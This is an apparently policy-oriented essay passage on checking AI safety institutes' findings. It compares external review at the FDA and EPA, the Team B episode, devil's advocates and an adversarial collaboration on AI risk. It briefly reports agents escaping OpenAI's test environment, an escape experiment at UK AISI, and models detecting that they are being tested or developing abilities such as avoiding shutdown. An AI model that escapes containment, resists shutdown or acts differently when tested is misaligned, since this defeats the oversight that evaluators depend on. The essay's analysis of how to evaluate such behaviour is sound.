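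Close agreement between the FDA and its advisory panels doesn't prove that the panels changed anyone's mind. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may have predicted the agency's decision, or that the agency may have picked a panel likely to support it. The agency could do this because it appoints temporary members for particular meetings, and they made up half the voters from 2017 to 2021. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members' recommendations matched the agency's action at 87.5% of meetings and permanent members' at 80.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

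The FDA can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not calling an advisory meeting. It held 14 advisory meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. McKenzie (2026) reports in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* that the agency went against its advisers in three of seven drug cases, compared with a usual rate of 16%. With only seven cases, chance would produce three or more departures about 9% of the time even at the usual rate.

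If an AI institute can choose when to consult outsiders, it can ask only when it expects their support. A rule could remove that choice by requiring outside review of, for example, every finding that goes to the prime minister.

### Fights over who reviews

In July 2026 an FDA panel considered four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing and weight loss. The FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favoured them. The panel was due to include people who promoted peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). It narrowly backed wider use of all four, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

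Ties can also be less visible. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) describes a study which found that patient and consumer representatives on these committees often have links to groups that drug companies fund.

The membership of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board has long been disputed. Congress established the board in 1978 so that outside scientists could examine the agency's technical work, but the agency's head appoints the members. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA grants, arguing that they couldn't judge their funder independently. Critics replied that the rule removed university researchers and left scientists with industry funding in place. Courts ruled against it in 2020. President Biden's administrator dismissed the whole board in 2021, as did the second Trump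 administration in January 2025.

Each side thought the other had packed the board. But members don't always side with the people who appointed them. In draft reports published at the end of 2019, a board made up mostly of Trump appointees said that several of the administration's plans to loosen environmental rules conflicted with established science. A review board for an AI institute would probably face the same purges, and fixed terms that outlast a government would give it some protection.

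### What the formaldehyde review changed

External review can improve an agency's reasoning even when its conclusion does not change. In 2010 EPA published a draft assessment of formaldehyde, a chemical found in glues and building materials. The draft concluded that breathing formaldehyde causes several cancers, including leukaemia. EPA had agreed to a review of the draft by the National Academies, a private body that advises the government on science, after David Vitter, a senator from Louisiana, blocked a nomination to a senior EPA post.

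In its 2011 report, the Academies' committee accepted that formaldehyde causes cancers of the nose and upper throat, but found that EPA had not adequately supported the claim about leukaemia. EPA had not clearly explained in the draft how it selected studies or weighed them against each other, and the committee had seen similar faults in other EPA assessments. The committee did not carry out its own assessment.

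This kind of review suits the problem of believers well. A reviewer doesn't need to know how EPA's scientists felt about chemicals to see that they hadn't shown how they got from the studies to the conclusion. EPA rewrote its methods, and in 2023 a second committee found that the evidence supported the new draft's findings. The final version, in 2024, still linked formaldehyde to leukaemia, though it made a narrower claim about one type. The first draft may therefore have been largely right, even though its writers couldn't yet show why.

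The whole process took 14 years, and people were exposed to formaldehyde throughout. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a comparable review of a single model would finish far too late to be useful. An institute could more usefully ask outsiders to review its standard methods before it applies them.

### Review by the White House

Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies such as the EPA to send major rules to a White House office before issuing them. The office checks whether the benefits justify the costs, usually within 90 days, though reviews can take much longer. In their theory, Bubb and Warren recommend this kind of reviewer for keen officials.

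White House review mainly concerns the threshold for acting, and an elected president has a better claim to set that than an agency scientist. But the office that conducts the review mostly examines rules that agencies propose and seldom asks why an agency has done nothing, which Bagley and Revesz criticised. It can therefore correct excessive caution but will rarely notice neglect.

White House review also brings in politics. In September 2011 President Obama told EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, citing the burden of regulation during an economic recovery. EPA's outside scientific advisers had supported tightening the limit. Obama was entitled to decide that the cost was too high, and his decision left the scientists' estimate of the harm on the public record. If a White House reviewer could also revise an AI institute's test results before publication, outsiders couldn't tell whether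 a change reflected a judgment about costs or a disagreement about the facts.

### Joint tests by several institutes

The AI institutes already check some methods together through an international network, which published its third joint exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. The AI Security Institute lists participants from nine members, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, but not the United States. Britain led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Three members, including the EU AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). In January 2026 the Korean and Singaporean institutes reported their own joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks, described in Singapore AISI's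 *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

Joint testing can catch an error that one team makes in building or scoring a test, but it is less help with an assumption that all the teams share. If one institute's alarm has raised a minister's estimate of the danger from 20% to 50%, as in the earlier example, a second alarm from an equally good but independent test raises it to 80%. If the second institute uses the first one's tasks and scoring rules and only confirms its arithmetic, the estimate should stay close to 50%.

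The network's exercises aim to develop common methods, which make results easier to compare but agreement between institutes less informative. The network could keep some of the benefit of independence by having one institute design its own test for a danger before seeing the others' tests for it. Institutes in different countries may also recruit from different circles, though no known survey has compared their staff's beliefs.

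### The auditors American companies have promised to hire

On 3 December 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that each company would hire an outside safety auditor by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The underlying accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

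So far the plan looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | American AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the plant | the researchers, by lot | the company |
| Who pays | the plant | a central fund | presumably the company |
| Who repeats the measurements | usually nobody | independent engineers, for 20% of readings | no arrangement reported |
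| Pay for accuracy | no | yes, in the second year | none reported |

An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, whatever the auditor believes about AI. The government could reduce that incentive by collecting a fee from all six companies and assigning the auditors itself. CAISI could then repeat some of the auditors' tests, if the administration gave it enough staff and let it publish the results.

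Assigning auditors would not enlarge the pool of qualified people. Many specialists who can test an advanced model come from the AI companies or from the safety community, including METR, whose reviewers have social ties to company staff. Accounting firms could supply auditors from outside both groups, but the firms would have to learn the subject or hire the same specialists.

### Who reviews the institutes

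UK AISI has no known standing panel of outsiders to check its findings before they reach ministers. The parliamentary committee that examined the institute in 2026 focused mostly on its powers. Members of Congress can question CAISI, but they can't examine test reports they haven't been given.

In 2023 the taskforce that became UK AISI announced a board of seven outside advisers. They included Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who both worry about an AI catastrophe. The others included the head of GCHQ and a leading doctor. There is no public record of the board checking test results.

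A panel with a few sceptics could still be useful. Suppose a report rests on an assumption that believers take for granted, and each reviewer who doesn't share it has a 30% chance of spotting the problem. A panel of nine believers would miss it. With two sceptics among the nine, the chance that at least one spots it is 51%, and with four it is 76%. A majority vote could keep the objection out of the panel's findings, so the panel would have to publish its members' disagreements.

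Reviewers would also need time. Andy Burnham read from UK AISI's letter to a parliamentary committee the day after the institute sent it. A review panel could have commented before then only if the institute had shown it a draft.

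## Adversarial staffing and organised dissent as remedies

An outside panel usually sees an assessment only after the institute's staff have chosen and run the tests. An institute could bring in disagreement earlier by hiring people who doubt that AI is dangerous to work on the same assessments as believers. It could instead appoint a devil's advocate, a member of the existing team assigned to argue against the team's conclusion. Or it could run an adversarial collaboration, in which people who really disagree settle in advance what test to run and what each result would mean.

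Any institute can appoint a devil's advocate, because the person in that role may privately agree with everyone else. Hiring sceptics and running adversarial collaborations both require people who actually disagree, who may be hard to find.

### Why two advocates can find more than one neutral investigator

Many courts hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer instead of asking one neutral lawyer to investigate both sides. *Advocates*, by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), explains why this can produce more evidence for less money. In their theory, pay can depend on the decision, but not on how hard anyone searched or what they found.

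Suppose a minister will change the rules for an AI model only if someone finds evidence for tightening or loosening them. If there is evidence on both sides, it cancels out and the rules stay the same. Searching for either kind takes 3 units of effort and succeeds a quarter of the time.

A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the rules change has a 25% chance of earning it after searching on one side. Searching on both sides raises the chance only to 37.5%, because the evidence from the second search sometimes cancels the evidence from the first. The bonus must therefore be 24 to make the second search worthwhile, and the minister pays 9 on average.

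The minister could instead hire two advocates, one who earns a bonus if the rules tighten and one who earns it if they loosen. Each earns the bonus when their own search succeeds and their opponent's fails, which happens 18.75% of the time. A bonus of 16 is enough to make both search, and the minister pays 6 on average for the same evidence. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would persuade the single investigator to search on both sides, because the second search wouldn't raise the chance of being paid.

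AI institutes don't pay bonuses for changing a minister's mind, but conviction can motivate staff in the same way. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the same line of theory, concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial experts, especially when each argues for one side. Similarly, Che and Kartik's adviser works harder in order to persuade a minister.

The arrangement fails if only one side has an advocate. If nobody argued for loosening the rules, then in a quarter of the successful cases for tightening them, contrary evidence would be missing from the record because nobody had looked for it. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that helps their opponent. That does little damage if the opponent can find the same evidence, so a sceptic at an institute would need access to the same models and transcripts as the believers.

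Advocates are less useful where nobody can verify the evidence, as with forecasts about unbuilt AI systems. Taking a side can also distort judgment, as it did for the forensic experts in Murrie's study. An institute needs advocates less if it can reward thorough testing directly, or if its staff want to know the answer, whatever it is.

### Real dissenters and appointed ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether an appointed critic can replace a sincere one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. The participant believed that three other people were taking part, but the researchers had written all their arguments beforehand. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some sessions the third argued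 for a high award, using the same arguments whether sincere or asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate.

The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion, and counted and rated the solutions participants proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than the devil's advocate, whether the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, privately disagreed with it or held an opinion nobody knew.

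Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She also said that a single challenger can free others to disagree with a majority, even if the challenger is wrong. That matters for an institute that can find only one sceptic for a team. But her experiments measured thoughts and proposals, not whether anyone reached a correct answer.

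A devil's advocate still seems better than no critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two opposing plans, over relying on experts without organised conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared the two methods in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan.

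De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams whose members disagreed more about their work tended to perform worse. This may be because struggling teams argue more, but the finding is still a reason to give dissent a defined place in an assessment rather than rely on constant argument to improve it.

### Team B

The best-known attempt to organise dissent inside a government concerned estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. In the mid-1970s, President Ford's intelligence advisory board thought the official estimates were too complacent. From 1963 to 1968, the CIA had indeed underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would build, partly because its analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wouldn't try to match the United States.

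The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted the board's proposal for a rival assessment, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it in 1976. Three outside groups, known as Team B, received the same data as the government's analysts. Two studied technical questions and the third studied Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who led the third group, recalls in *Team B* (1986) that he chose its members himself. Those at its first meeting included Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defence secretary, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Paul Warnke, an arms control official, complained that the members had all "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*).

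Pipes's group concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, compares the group's claims with what happened.

| Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| a mobile defence against missiles | the Soviet Union never fielded one |
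| a possible upgrade of SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | none upgraded |
| a military build-up at a growing pace | Soviet leaders had just slowed their spending |
| possible direct military challenges to the West within ten years | by 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament |

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. He had helped negotiate arms control with the Soviet Union, a policy that many of Team B's supporters opposed, but readers can check his claims about the bombers and missiles without trusting him. All the mistakes he lists exaggerated the Soviet threat.

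Team B's treatment of missing evidence is the closest parallel to the fear that believers in AI risk will bias safety institutes. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and Team B treated this as ominous instead of reassuring. An AI evaluator who takes a clean test result as a sign that the model is hiding something could be making the same mistake, though models do sometimes detect that they are being tested. The evaluator should be able to say what result would count as reassuring.

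The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) approved of outside criticism in principle but found the group on Soviet aims "so structured that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". The committee criticised the CIA for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. It thought more of the two technical groups, which had a real exchange with the government's analysts. The committee didn't judge whose estimates were right, and Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could assess the quality of the estimates without doing so.

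Defenders of the exercise had a reasonable answer to the charge that it was one-sided. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote that a group meant to find out why earlier estimates had been too low would naturally include people who believed they had been too low. Pipes argued that some CIA analysts had shared his group's view but that the agency's official consensus had silenced them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the report, says that some of the faults the report identified in American intelligence persist.

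Moynihan's argument justifies including a one-sided team as one voice among several, but not treating it as a neutral check. If UK AISI's staff are mostly worried about AI, a panel of committed sceptics might find errors the staff had missed, but its members would need the same scrutiny.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, tried an adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also funded the project.

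The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes". These were questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change someone's estimate of the long-term risk of existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

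| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
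| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The arguments moved people even less than the medians suggest. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI. The sceptics' median hardly changed, even though the organisers did more to inform them about the case for worry than to inform the concerned participants about the case against it. They asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on the case for worry and arranged three question sessions with experts on AI risk, which most of the sceptics attended.

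Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. They largely agreed on whether very capable AI was coming, but differed over how soon it would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinctions that humans, a more intelligent species, had caused among other large animals.

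One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic effects over the next few years and many measures of AI's ability were weak cruxes. Testing for dangerous abilities, as an AI institute does, is therefore one of the few near-term sources of evidence that could bring the two sides slightly closer.

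The sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations, not theoretical arguments. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 may be the kind of evidence they had in mind, but nobody is known to have asked the sceptics since.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned participants relied on longer arguments because predicting a break with history takes more steps. Another reader agreed that this was probably why, but replied that a complicated argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade good forecasters. The project had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't settle whether the argument for concern is weak. It does show that an institute shouldn't expect a sceptic and a believer to agree after two months in the same team.

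Sceptics and believers may not have to agree about the probability of the risk. Many of the sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who would act on a 1% risk can support the same precautions as someone who believes the risk is 25%.

Adversarial collaborations on narrower questions have gone better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the research was better. The survey misses teams that fell apart, because all the respondents had finished or nearly finished their projects. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the paper, also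 helped to run the AI project.

One finished example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), tested rival theories about whether conservatives, extremists or neither group are worse at revising their beliefs when they see evidence. In two studies with 6,181 people, the answer depended on how the researchers asked the question. A team that favoured one theory might have run only the version that supported it.

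### Putting a sceptic on each assessment

An AI institute could use the same method for a single test. In UK AISI's escape experiment, the model's success rate was 45% excluding the runs in which it refused, and about 16% including them. A believer and a sceptic could have agreed on which rate to use as the main figure before either knew which would look more alarming.

They would also need to agree on how strongly each result counts as evidence. In the earlier example, the sceptic starts at 2% and the believer at 20%. If the sceptic thinks an alarm is just as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, no number of alarms will change the sceptic's estimate. If both accept beforehand that an alarm is four times as likely from a dangerous model, five independent alarms will raise the sceptic's estimate to about 95% and the believer's to above 99%.

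Few qualified sceptics may want a job that pays less than industry. Short projects might attract more of them, and the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration worked more than twice as many hours as their opponents. Institutes could also borrow sceptics from universities. Sceptics at AI companies know the technology, but they would have to stay away from their employers' models. If no sceptic is available, a devil's advocate is a reasonable second choice.

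To fill a quota for sceptics, an institute would have to ask applicants how likely they think a catastrophe is, and a government could use the answers to exclude whichever side it dislikes. Reagan's appointees at the EPA asked candidates whether they were "tree huggers", and in 2026 the White House reportedly removed Collin Burns over his ties to Anthropic. Applicants would also learn which answer would help them get hired.

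An institute could give every applicant two flawed studies, one alarming and one reassuring, and hire people who find the faults in both. This would test for the skill that matters without asking about opinions, though it wouldn't guarantee a mix of beliefs. Once hired, staff could give their forecasts in confidence to someone outside management, who would use them only to put people with different views on the same team.

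### Minority opinions and protection for dissenters

American intelligence estimates have long recorded disagreements between agencies. In 1966 the Air Force alone dissented from the view that the Soviet Union would settle for fewer missiles and bombers than the United States, and it was right. In 1976 the armed services dissented again, arguing that the Soviet Union was seeking a dominant position in the world. The State Department dissented in the opposite direction, and later events supported its view. Nobody could have known in advance which dissenter to trust, but a president who read the estimates could at least see that the experts disagreed.

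The Senate committee recommended that estimates "openly express differences of judgment" and give the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each view. Its own report included separate statements by three senators, two of whom defended Team B. An AI institute could likewise include differing views whenever it advises ministers. UK AISI's letter to the prime minister in November 2026 could have included a paragraph from any senior evaluator who thought it too alarming or too mild, explaining what evidence would change that person's mind.

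Staff won't write dissenting paragraphs if dissent gets them fired. EPA managers retaliated against scientists who disagreed with them, and evaluators on probation or temporary contracts are easier to remove. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long let employees file a "differing professional opinion", which goes to a review panel with one member chosen from names the employee proposes. No AI safety institute appears to have published similar rules. Such rules should protect a believer who thinks a report is too reassuring as well as a sceptic who thinks it exaggerates.

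Minority opinions can mislead if they make a lopsided disagreement look even. Suppose 19 of 20 evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 90% and one puts it at 10%. The average estimate is 86%, but a minister who reads one memo from each side and gives them equal weight will arrive at 50%. The institute should report how many evaluators hold each view, and it shouldn't make up an opposing case when a measurement has settled the question.

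Companies would also quote any dissent that suited them, and they already benefit when an argument goes unresolved. When FDA reviewers disagree about a new drug, it stays off the market until someone decides, but an AI company can release its model while UK AISI's staff are still arguing. An institute could prevent dissent from delaying a warning by giving dissenters a few days to write their objection and then sending ministers the advice with the objection attached.
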